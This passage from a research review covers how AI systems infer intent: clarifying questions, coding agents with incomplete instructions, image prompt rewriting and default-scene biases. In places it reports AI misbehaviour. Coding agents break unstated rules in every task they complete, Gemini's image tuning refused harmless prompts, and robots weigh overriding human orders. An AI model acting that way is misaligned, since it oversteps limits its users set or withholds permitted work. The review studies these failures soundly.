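Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features, using a robot that adopts whichever preferences best explain the orders. Almost any single order makes sense under some set of preferences, so the robot should nearly always agree with an order considered alone. For the first ten rounds, the robot obeys while checking whether it would have agreed with each order. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one that always trusted its own inferences when features were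 missing, and did no worse when none were.

The simulated person's mistakes are random, whereas real mistakes often have a pattern, such as mixing up two cities. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people do not behave like their model. They conclude that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should lean towards obedience while their models of people are still poor.

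### Training a model to choose its questions

Real prompts don't come with a list of possible readings and their probabilities, so a model has to learn which questions tend to be worth asking. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to do this for image generation. They took long descriptions of photographs written by people and used a language model to split each one into separate details, such as the colour of a car. They hid between one and 15 of these details and turned the rest into a short, natural request. Another language model played the user. It had the full description but was told to reveal only what the assistant asked about.

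After asking its questions, the assistant wrote a new description for the image generator, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that the description included. The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and the researchers compared each attempt's reward with the average for that request. Most attempts include the details that are easy to guess, so those details barely raise an attempt above the average. An attempt does well if its questions recover details that the other attempts missed.

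The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When it could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it could not ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so training improved its questioning but not its guessing. When the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early, asking fewer questions and recovering fewer details.

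The researchers then tested the trained and untrained assistants with people. They kept the data of 76 participants, who completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt meant to reproduce it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Each participant used each assistant for half of their rounds.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
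|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity between image and photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain in similarity between final and reference descriptions | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time in seconds | 534 | 440 |
| Words in questions and answers together | 194.5 | 266.8 |

The trained assistant roughly doubled the gains, measured from the participant's first prompt, before any questions. It also needed about two fewer answers per round and a minute and a half less time. But participants had to read and write more, because its questions were about 21 words longer on average and their answers about 17 words longer. The advantage was clearest in rounds with three to five answers and was not significant in rounds with one answer or none, which suggests that the questions were responsible.

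Both gains are small on a scale where a perfect match scores 1, possibly because the first prompts were already detailed, with a median of 74 words. The scores also do not measure whether a participant would have noticed the difference. The study shows that good questions take less time than poor ones, but it had no separate group that received no questions, so it could not test whether asking is faster than guessing.

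Unlike the teacher, the participants also had the unusual advantage of being able to answer any question by looking at a photograph.

### Asking with pictures

Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, studied people who had their own ideas for a picture and nothing to copy. Their system asks multiple-choice questions with images as the options, so users can recognise a preference without describing it. In their example, when someone asks for "an app icon for hiking", the system shows a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail and asks which should be the main element. The user can click one, or choose "Other" and type an answer.

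A language model proposes the features that the request leaves open, such as lighting or style, and estimates how likely the user is to want each option. The system then scores each possible question:

score = importance of the feature × entropy of the options

Entropy measures uncertainty. An even choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, a 70/30 choice 0.88 bits, and a 95/5 choice 0.29 bits. If a feature with a 95/5 split matters twice as much as one with a 70/30 split, it would score about 0.57 against the other's 0.88, so the system would ask about the less important feature first. The score ranks the questions but does not include the effort of answering them, and the user decides when to stop.

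In a study with 128 people, half used this system and half wrote and rewrote prompts by hand, for up to 15 minutes. Those who answered the system's questions rated the match with their intentions 19.8% higher and generated fewer images before they were satisfied, 4.88 on average compared with 8.06. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how demanding they found the work, although this doesn't prove that the effort was equal.

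The scoring formula's contribution is less clear. Wen and colleagues ran a separate test with simulated users on professional design tasks and measured how closely the images resembled a reference. The original prompts scored 0.471, and automatic rewriting without questions scored 0.513. Letting the language model pick questions without the formula scored 0.596, and the full system scored 0.613. The margins of error are much wider than the difference between the last two scores, so most of the improvement seems to come from asking questions at all.

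The two image studies measured different things. Pranav M R and colleagues could compare results with an objective target, but their task was artificial. Wen and colleagues let people pursue their own ideas, so the study had to rely on participants' opinions of the results. Some participants said the options had made them realise they cared about things such as the lighting. The value-of-information formula doesn't cover this, because it treats the user's preferences as fixed.

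### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Coding tasks give a clearer measure of how useful an answer is, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 reports of real software problems by removing details such as error messages. The agents worked with the full report, the shortened one, or the shortened one and a simulated user who had the full report.

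When the researchers required the agents to interact, the answers raised the share of problems solved by up to 74% compared with the shortened report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-information performance. Two older open models, DeepSeek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached 59% and 54%.

The agents rarely asked questions without being told to. In a separate test, the researchers mixed full and shortened reports and told the agents that they could ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the shortened reports. When the instructions said that asking was critical to success, this fell to 18%, and it also asked fewer unnecessary questions about the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked anything under any instructions. Llama, with moderate encouragement, asked questions about roughly 95% of the full reports. The agents made these mistakes even though the difference between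 the two kinds of report was obvious.

The agents also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked what behaviour the user expected, which the code could not reveal. DeepSeek and Qwen asked straight away, often about things they could have looked up, and some of DeepSeek's questions were too technical for a typical user to answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information affect success on coding tasks and uses the results to train a model to ask questions.

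These models are now old, and newer tests better show how large the problem still is. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client before it starts work and gets no help afterwards. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five planted gaps. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, and it can question a simulated human at any time.

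| Test and model | No questions | Questions allowed | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Same test, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 39.3% | 90.7% |
| Same tasks, GPT-5.4 | 5% or less | 17.3% | 86.0% |
| Trinh and colleagues, software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5% or less | 9.4% | 69.1% |

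The results differ so much partly because Li and colleagues told the agents to clarify the critical details, whereas Trinh and colleagues tested whether agents would notice the gaps. The scoring also matters, since an agent that finds three of four gaps still fails the task. On the software tasks, no model found more than 37% of the gaps.

Li and colleagues quizzed the agents separately on what the client wanted. Depending on the model, the agents answered incorrectly about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements, even though the client had fully explained them. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 of the 100 jobs.

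Newer models do ask without prompting, but unevenly and late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with questions, GPT-5.2 first asked on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude 50%. Training may partly explain this, since people comparing responses may prefer a finished answer to a question.

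Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, studied which gaps in instructions go unnoticed. In 20,160 runs, they left out a task's goal, context or constraints, or made them ambiguous. A constraint is a limit on what the agent may do, such as a rule against opening protected files. When the goal was missing, agents completed only 13.8% of the tasks. When a constraint was missing, agents completed 77.5%, about as many as with full instructions, but they broke the unstated rule in every task they completed.

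The agents got no replies to their questions. To estimate what replies would have achieved, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. The second figure is low because the agents hardly ever asked, apparently in about one run in 20, judging from the published rates.

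Blaming an agent for breaking an unstated rule is a little unfair. But here, as in the backup example, a wrong action does more damage than an unfinished job. An agent can tell that something is missing when the goal is unclear, but a clear goal with no stated limits gives it no apparent reason to ask.

### Requirements the user doesn't know

Asking works only if the user has the answer. In an example from *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this and couldn't usefully answer a question about it, so the agent has to read the records.

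Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that the agent could discover from the project. They tested the same models with an instruction to treat the request as complete and with an instruction to treat it as evidence of what the user needed. The second instruction raised the share of requirements met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points in the eight strongest models. Kimi-K3, for example, went from 34.7% to 68.8%, compared with 92.2% when the request stated every requirement.

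This result strongly favours inferring over obeying, but the researchers had made sure that the agent could find evidence pointing to one answer. It would have no such evidence of a teacher's preference for cartoons. The researchers also examined 100 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, and found that 56% of the opening requests left out something the project turned out to need. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project. For the rest, it would have had to ask or wait for a correction.

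The models often failed even after finding the evidence. In 21 of 100 failed attempts the researchers examined, the agent never fixed a problem that its own check had printed.

### Whether questions annoy people

Someone who asks for a picture of a bat may not want to answer a series of questions first. The studies with human participants give this some support. In the study by Wen and colleagues, participants rated only 53% of the questions as useful. Some found the series too long, and others wanted to skip a question or go back. In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants could stop at any time, and the median round ended after three answers.

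Still, neither study found that questions made the work slower or more tiring than the alternative it tested. People who answered picture questions reported no more effort than those who wrote prompts by hand, and better questions shortened the rounds. This suggests that the annoyance comes largely from poor questions, which were common in the coding tests. Trinh and colleagues found that only 26% to 57% of the agents' questions concerned one of the planted gaps. They therefore score agents with a measure that combines how many gaps they find and how many of their questions are relevant. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions scores 14.5%. They also used this measure to train a 32-billion-parameter model, which then asked better questions and passed more tasks.

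The acceptable number of questions depends on the stakes. In tests by Li and colleagues, asking questions raised GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate by 43 percentage points. On a job worth $4,000, that is an expected gain of about $1,700, enough to pay for many hours of a client's time. This estimate is crude because the tasks are simplified versions of the original jobs, but even a tenth of it would justify a few questions. When a picture takes seconds to make, drawing one and letting the user object may be quicker than asking. Wen and colleagues note that their system, which saves about three images per person, is more useful when each image takes 30 to 60 seconds. AI companies settle part of this trade-off in advance with written rules on when a model should ask.

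All the evidence on annoyance comes from paid volunteers in a study about making images. The coding tests used simulated users, who never lose patience or become unavailable. A real client might do either, which is one reason Li and colleagues made the agents ask all their questions before starting work.

Asking everything at the start can miss gaps that only become visible during the work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of each database task but no access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent could avoid this by first exploring without changing anything, and then asking the user its questions together.

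## How image systems fill in short prompts

An image system that does not ask the user questions can let the generator fill in the details a prompt leaves out, or it can use prompt rewriting, in which a language model adds many of those details first.

Suppose the teacher types "a family having breakfast" into a system that rewrites prompts. The rewrite in this table is invented but resembles published examples.

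| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| User's prompt | "a family having breakfast" |
| Language model's rewrite | "A smiling mother, father and two young children share pancakes and orange juice at a wooden kitchen table. Soft morning light falls through the window. Warm, realistic photograph." |
| Generator | Turns noise into a picture that fits the rewrite, and settles whatever the rewrite leaves open, such as faces and hair |
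| Image | A sunny photograph of four people eating pancakes |

Every detail in the rewrite is compatible with what the teacher typed, but the teacher needed a cartoon and a bowl of fruit for the worksheet. The generator receives only the rewrite, so it can't distinguish the teacher's words, such as "family", from details a language model added, such as "pancakes". A generator that follows prompts more closely will also follow these additions more closely.

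### Why DALL-E 3 needed long prompts

In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues explain why OpenAI added this step to DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and people who write captions leave out most of what is visible. They seldom mention the sink in a kitchen or the stop sign beside a road. Some captions do not describe the picture at all. One photograph of a bathtub came with a line about a plumbing website. Betker and colleagues suspected that such captions were why generators often ignored words in a prompt.

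OpenAI trained a model to write captions, then trained it further on long descriptions that covered the background, colours, style and any visible text. It used this model to recaption the whole training set. To test whether this helped, OpenAI trained three generators on the same images, one with the original captions, one with mostly short synthetic captions and one with mostly long synthetic captions. On an automatic measure of how well pictures match text, both generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly higher than the other on ordinary captions and much higher on long ones. A higher share of synthetic captions gave better results, so OpenAI used 95% for DALL-E 3. The other 5% were original captions, meant to keep the generator from picking up the captioning model's quirks, such as starting every caption with "a".

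The drawback was that generators tend to do badly on inputs unlike their training data, and four-word prompts were now rare in that data. Betker and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 lengthen the prompts first. They tested this on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. A version of GPT-4 that can view images judged whether each picture matched the original prompt.

| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts | Gain in points |
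|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% | 10.6 |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% | 3.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% | 4.2 |

DALL-E 3 gained the most from rewriting, as one would expect if its training had made it depend on long prompts. The other two generators also gained a little, so rewriting does more than fix a problem that synthetic captions caused. Rewriting can also clarify a puzzling request. GPT-4 turned "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter" into a scene where a customer holds a gigantic coin and the cashier hands over a tiny pizza.

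### What users can see and switch off

Rewriting was still common in 2026, though companies differed in how much control over it they offered. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Image generation* describes how a conversational model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the prompt. Developers can read the revised text, but the documentation mentions no setting to turn revision off. A separate OpenAI guide with the same title, dated September 2026, covers the newer models GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst and Flare. Developers can use these through a conversational model or prompt them directly, which at least keeps the conversational model from changing the words.

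According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, prompt rewriting is on by default for Imagen 3 and 4, but developers can turn it off. Google Cloud warns that doing so may affect image quality and how well the images match the prompt. This would make sense if Imagen, like DALL-E 3, was trained on long captions. Developers using DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service can't disable or customise the rewrite, according to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*.

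| Service | Can developers read the rewrite? | Can they switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through a conversational model | Yes | No setting described |
| Google Cloud, Imagen 3 and 4 | Only if the prompt has fewer than 30 words | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure, DALL-E 3 | Yes | No |

Google's 30-word limit prevents developers from inspecting rewrites of the most detailed prompts. However, Google's web console has a button that expands a prompt and lets the user edit the result before generating an image. The teacher could use it to change "photograph" to "cartoon" and "pancakes" to "fruit". In a third-party app built on one of these services, the teacher would see the rewrite only if the app displayed it.

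### What the rewrite adds and what it loses

Betker and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "extremely detailed and descriptive" prompts and gave it sample answers. In the sample answer to a request to draw a frog playing dominoes, the frog wears a jacket and jeans and plays against an elderly raccoon in a forest. The opponent is a fair inference, since dominoes usually takes two players, but nothing in the request suggests the jeans.

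The tests of DALL-E 3 could not show whether users minded such additions. OpenAI had told the DrawBench judge to ignore objects that the prompt did not mention. In a separate comparison, people chose the picture that better matched the rewritten caption, so the elderly raccoon would have counted in a picture's favour.

Rewriting a prompt can resolve an ambiguity but also add details that the user doesn't want. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". Grammatically, the scarf could belong to either animal. The rewrite puts it on the otter, which is the more likely reading, but also makes both animals "cute and friendly" and the style "heartwarming", which the user didn't ask for. Someone who wanted a slightly sinister picture would have to reverse those additions.

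Rewriting can also remove part of a request, sometimes on purpose. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from prompts and made branded objects generic. For example, "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "a political leader" on the same beach. This change enforces a safety rule, but the picture may not show the person the user named.

The length limits in GPT-4's instructions, which called for between 15 and 80 words, cause other losses. GPT-4 would have to cut more than half of a 200-word prompt. It would also have to add at least eight words to the seven in "a grey circle on a white background", even if the user wants nothing else in the image.

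Rewriters also tend to add the same details when a prompt leaves something open. Google Cloud shows two rewrites of a prompt for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh. In both, the raccoon wears a suit, a crisp white shirt and a bow tie, against a background of blue, green and yellow, with dramatic lighting. "Formal clothes" could also have meant a ball gown or a naval uniform.

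Some newer research systems check the finished picture instead of relying on a longer prompt. In *FiRe* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a single model draws a picture, splits the prompt into separate requirements and answers a question about each, such as "Is the oven pink?" The model then edits the parts that fail. On GenEval++, a test of prompts that combine several requirements, this raised the score from 0.379 for the first picture to 0.491 after two rounds of correction. The checks cover only what someone could verify by looking. The model drops words such as "beautiful" and "vibrant" before splitting the prompt, so they can influence the first picture but not the corrections. Questions about the requested items would also miss unrequested additions, such as an extra raccoon.

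### Vague pictures or varied ones

Hutchinson and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2022. They point out that writers omit what goes without saying, such as that people in a picture wear clothes. Writers also omit objects that an event requires, such as the knife when a monkey cuts a cake. Other details depend on the country, like which side a car's steering wheel is on. Hardly anyone mentions the camera, although a low viewpoint can make a person look powerful.

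They describe two policies for handling such gaps. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture should fit every scene the text fits and no others, which is the idea behind the stick figures and turned backs mentioned earlier. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of pictures that together cover the possible readings. For the breakfast prompt, one picture might show a grandmother and a toddler eating rice porridge, and another might show a family of seven sharing flatbread.

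Hutchinson and colleagues consider variety the more practical policy for systems that can return several pictures. They leave open how to measure variety and which possibilities belong in the set. Both policies require the system to keep whatever the prompt states, so a viewer should be able to count eight buildings in a picture of "eight tall buildings".

An image system that returns one picture per request can vary its pictures only between requests, so a user who makes a single request won't see the range of possible results. Google Cloud's Imagen service returns four pictures by default, but OpenAI's returns one.

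### People the prompt does not describe

When a system guesses wrong about a tablecloth, the user loses a minute on another attempt, but making the same guess about people's race, sex or age in millions of pictures can also reinforce a stereotype. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of "a boss addressing workers". English lets the writer leave out whether the boss is a man or a woman, but most pictures will show one or the other, and a generator that relies on its training data is likely to draw a man.

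Before releasing DALL-E 3, OpenAI found a skew of this kind in an early trial, where the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. Some users presumably asked for a young woman, so the trial does not cleanly measure the system's defaults. OpenAI nevertheless describes the same skew as the system's default, along with a generally Western point of view. An overall average can also hide opposite skews, since a system could draw mostly women and still make nearly every boss a man.

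The trial is three years old, so newer measurements are needed to tell how large the skew is now. The wedding pictures in the 2026 test by Dai and colleagues showed that it persists on at least some prompts.

OpenAI's remedy was to have ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to prompts that didn't specify them. OpenAI scored different versions of ChatGPT's instructions on how well the rewritten prompts met its guidelines. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the revised ones 64.0. Adding a second language model to rewrite the prompt again raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI released the simpler version because the extra step would have added delay and complexity. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and they measure the wording of the prompts, not the people in the finished pictures.

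The remedy sometimes added people where none belonged. In a scene about tiny potato kings, the rewrite placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. Describing a person could also change other parts of the image. When OpenAI added the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the park changed too. In another test, when a guitarist was described as Asian, the violinist beside him also tended to look Asian, though the prompt didn't specify the violinist's race. Describing the guitarist as African did not have this effect.

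OpenAI concedes that its choice of people may not match the population of any particular culture or region. The right mix is hard to determine. The teacher will receive a picture of one family and may want it to resemble the families of the children in the class, which a worldwide average cannot ensure.

### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, about three weeks after launching the feature. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports that Gemini had produced racially diverse groups when asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and had added non-white people to pictures of the US Founding Fathers. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* dates the suspension to Thursday, 22 February. Google published an explanation the next day.

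In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan writes that Google tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for cases that clearly should not show a range. Raghavan says that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get an accurate response. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

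Raghavan does not say whether the tuning changed the generator or the prompts it received, so his explanation does not show that prompt rewriting was to blame. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised better testing and launch processes.

Gemini's historical pictures and DALL-E 3's early defaults are opposite errors.

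| | The prompt determines who the people are | The prompt leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| The system varies people | Error: a racially diverse group of Nazi-era German soldiers | Reasonable: a range of football players |
| The system draws its usual people | Right only if its usual people happen to fit | Error: a white couple at every wedding |

Raising or lowering the overall variety reduces one error but increases the other. The system has to recognise whether the prompt determines who the people are, which is not always clear from the wording. "A Black teacher" specifies race, but "a German soldier in 1943" does not, so the system has to infer the constraint from history, much as a human illustrator would. Following the prompt more literally would not have prevented Gemini's error, because a racially diverse platoon contradicts nothing in the prompt. Someone designing a stage production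 with a mixed cast might want varied Founding Fathers, but would probably say so in the prompt.

### Writing more to regain control

A user who dislikes the system's guesses can write a more detailed prompt. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023) examined how people do this, using public Midjourney prompts from early 2023. It grouped the prompts into 107,051 threads, each a series of attempts at one picture. Midjourney offered four pictures per prompt, and users could request a larger version of any of them, which the study treated as a sign of satisfaction.

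| Average per prompt | User enlarged a picture | User did not |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.67 | 14.78 |
| Share of "magic words" | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 |

In threads of ten or more prompts, the prompts tended to get longer over the first ten attempts and include a larger share of "magic words", popular additions such as "8K" and "highly detailed" that add little information about the scene. Perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict, fell over the same attempts.

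Don-Yehiya and colleagues found some evidence for two explanations. Users may have been adding details they had left out, which would account for the longer and more complex sentences. They may also have been learning which phrases Midjourney responded to well, which would account for the words with little content. A company that trains a new model on such prompts could mistake habits that people picked up from the old model for their natural way of describing a picture.

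The effects are small. A classifier given only the prompt was right 58.2% of the time about whether the user had enlarged a picture, compared with 50% for guessing. Most threads contained one or two prompts, and only 645 had ten or more, so the trends describe unusually persistent users.

Some long prompts became shorter. The researchers divided the threads by whether the prompt grew or shrank, and the two groups ended up at similar lengths. They suggest that a certain range of lengths may work well. But part of this pattern could be chance, because an unusually short first prompt is more likely to grow whatever the user is trying to do.

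Automatic rewriting makes it harder for users to learn from their attempts. Microsoft notes that the process is not deterministic, so the same prompt can lead to different pictures. A user who changes one word cannot be sure whether that word or a new rewrite changed the picture.

### Where words stop being efficient

Wagner and colleagues interpret the Midjourney results as movement along a *ladder of specification*. At the first stage, users leave details unstated. At the second, they state them fully, and at the third, they state more than should be necessary, as in "a cat, not a dog". Prompts that say "no extra fingers" belong to the third stage, since nobody would need to tell a human illustrator that.

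Longer prompts eventually become an inefficient way to give instructions. Wagner and colleagues prove this by comparing two costs in bits. A description in words takes at least σ + Δ. Here σ is how much information about the intended picture the result must carry for the user to accept it. Δ is the *translation gap*, the overhead of using a general-purpose language to describe one kind of thing. Specifying the picture directly, for example pixel by pixel, takes H + R, where H is the average information in a picture of that kind and R is any waste in the format. Words can no longer be the shorter option once σ reaches

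σ* = H + R − Δ

If an icon has 8 by 8 pixels, each black or white, and every pattern is equally likely, H is 64 bits. If the format wastes nothing and the translation gap is 20 bits, the threshold is 44 bits. When one pattern in 1,024 would satisfy the user, σ is 10 bits, and a description needs at least 30 bits, compared with 64 for listing every pixel. If the user is so particular that σ is 50 bits, a description needs at least 70, so listing the pixels is shorter.

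The formula is more convincing for exact requests than for loose ones. It counts the full translation gap even if any picture would do, though the user would then not have to write anything. It also counts only length and ignores difficulty. Typing "a smiley face" is easier than typing 64 ones and zeros, and many people who can describe a breakfast cannot draw one. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the effort of learning and using formal languages may raise the threshold, but argue that it should still exist.

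They recommend using words for whatever can stay loose and a sketch or mask for layout and specific details. A mask marks the area of a picture that the system may change. According to OpenAI's guide, its models already support masks, reference images and edits over several turns, but precise placement of elements is still one of their weaknesses. If the fruit bowl has to sit in the lower left corner of the worksheet, clear of the text, the teacher may do better to mark the spot than to keep describing it.

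## When a model gives the usual answer to an unusual request

An image generator asked for a clock showing 2:35 will often draw one showing 10:10, because that time is more common in its training data. The result can be mistaken for intent inference because it departs from the wording, but the request is clear and hardly anyone who types "2:35" wants 10:10.

### How a common scene outweighs clear words

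A strong prior can outweigh the words of a request, as in the earlier example of the easy exam. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each reading by the chance that someone who meant it would write those words. Suppose a prompt asks for "a horse riding an astronaut", and the astronaut is on top in 999 of every 1,000 pictures where one rides the other. Suppose also that people who want the horse on top write these words 90% of the time, and people who want the usual scene write them by mistake 1% of the time. With the share of pictures as the prior, the person is still about 11 times as likely to want the usual scene.

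| Reading | Prior | Chance of these words | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse on top | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.00090 | 8% |
| Astronaut on top | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.00999 | 92% |

The wording favours the horse on top by 90 to 1, but the prior favours the astronaut on top by 999 to 1, so the usual scene is still more likely.

These numbers, which favor drawing the usual picture, almost certainly don't describe real users, because few people swap the two nouns by accident. If one person in 10,000 did, the probability that the user wanted the horse on top would be 90%. The prior is also doubtful, because it is based on existing pictures rather than on what people who type such prompts want. An image generator doesn't do this calculation, but it can behave as if it gave the words too little weight.

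### Clocks, full glasses and swapped riders

Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, had 52 image models generate pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. The models probably learned this from watch advertisements, which nearly always show that time.

Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for a picture of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. When the prompt gave the times in digits, all three clocks were right in 34% of the pictures, and all three showed 10:10 in 21%. Describing where each hand should point did no better, at 30%. Adding a simple drawing of the dials to that description raised the figure to 75%, though some models also copied the drawing's plain style, which may have made the clocks easier to draw.

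| Model | Clocks at 10:10 with no time given (of 27) | All correct, digits (of 9 pictures) | All correct, description | All correct, description and drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 6 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 24 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Grok Imagine 2.0 | 21 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 22 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| MAI Image 2.5 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
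| Ideogram 4.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Flux.2 Max | 27 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Some current systems can draw unusual times from text alone, while others ignore the requested time completely. Seedream 5 Pro has a strong tendency to draw 10:10, but not when the prompt gives a time in digits. Ideogram 4.5 shows little of this tendency but never got all three clocks right from text, so its problem is probably with placing the hands. Across the 20 models, 136 of the 309 wrong or unreadable clocks in the digits test showed 10:10, so the tendency directly explains less than half of the errors.

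In six pictures from a pilot, the model printed the requested time as text on the dial, for example in the date window, but left the hands at 10:10. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found the same default in four models, which drew 10:10 on 26% to 48% of their readable clocks even though the requested times varied.

Image models also have well-known difficulty drawing a wine glass full to the brim, since photographs usually show a glass less than half full. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) lists similar prompts, such as a cup of coffee filled to the brim, and shows closed image systems failing on prompts of this kind. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) still uses "A horse riding an astronaut" as a test prompt, but with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, and without giving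 a score. There seems to be no systematic 2026 score for either the wine glass or the horse, so it is uncertain which of the newest systems can draw them. The clock results suggest that success would vary a lot between models.

### Objects the prompt excludes

*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight image systems on prompts that mention something without asking for it to appear. Some prompts asked for a scene without a particular object, such as a bathroom without a horse. GPT-Image-1.5, Ideogram v3 and the first Nano Banana drew the excluded object in at most 12% of these pictures, while five open models drew it in 34% to 64%. Exclusions written by real users were harder, and the eight systems together got 60% of those pictures wrong.

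Bathrooms don't usually contain horses, so a prior about bathrooms can't be the cause. When the researchers replaced the object's name with a blank, the object appeared in at most 9% of the pictures. The more likely cause is a pattern the model learned from captions, which nearly always name what a picture contains and seldom what it lacks.

Measurements inside three open models fit this explanation. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of the prompt as it generates an image. The models gave an object's name 83% to 90% as much attention when the prompt only mentioned the object as when the prompt requested it. They gave words such as "no" and "hidden" only 60% to 76% as much attention as an ordinary word.

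Prompt rewriting can reduce errors or increase them. Ideogram's rewriter often deletes the unwanted object from the prompt, and its rewrites cut the open models' error rate on simple exclusions to 11% or less. The rewriter for Alibaba's Qwen-Image tends to keep the word and state that the object is absent, which raised Qwen-Image's own error rate from 64% to 81%. A teacher who doesn't want a dog in the breakfast picture may therefore do best to leave the word "dog" out of the prompt.

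Leaving an object out of the prompt is not enough to keep it out of the picture when the scene usually contains it. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a desk without a lamp", where a generator might add a lamp even if the prompt never mentioned one. A prompt rewriter also can't simply delete "a non-wooden bench", an example from *NegT2IBench* (2026), because the picture still needs a bench.

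Gautam and colleagues measured how much negation changes the picture. GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana scored only about 0.09, and open models scored below 0.038. Huang and colleagues found low error rates for the same two systems, but Gautam's benchmark also covers negated attributes, relations and nested negations, which are probably harder than leaving a horse out of a bathroom. Both systems now have successors, which may do better.

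### Altered puzzles and instructions that break habits

The examples used to train chatbots rarely ask for a wrong answer, or for a sentence with exactly two typos. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,012 questions that go against this training, half in English and half in Chinese. The first version came out in September 2025.

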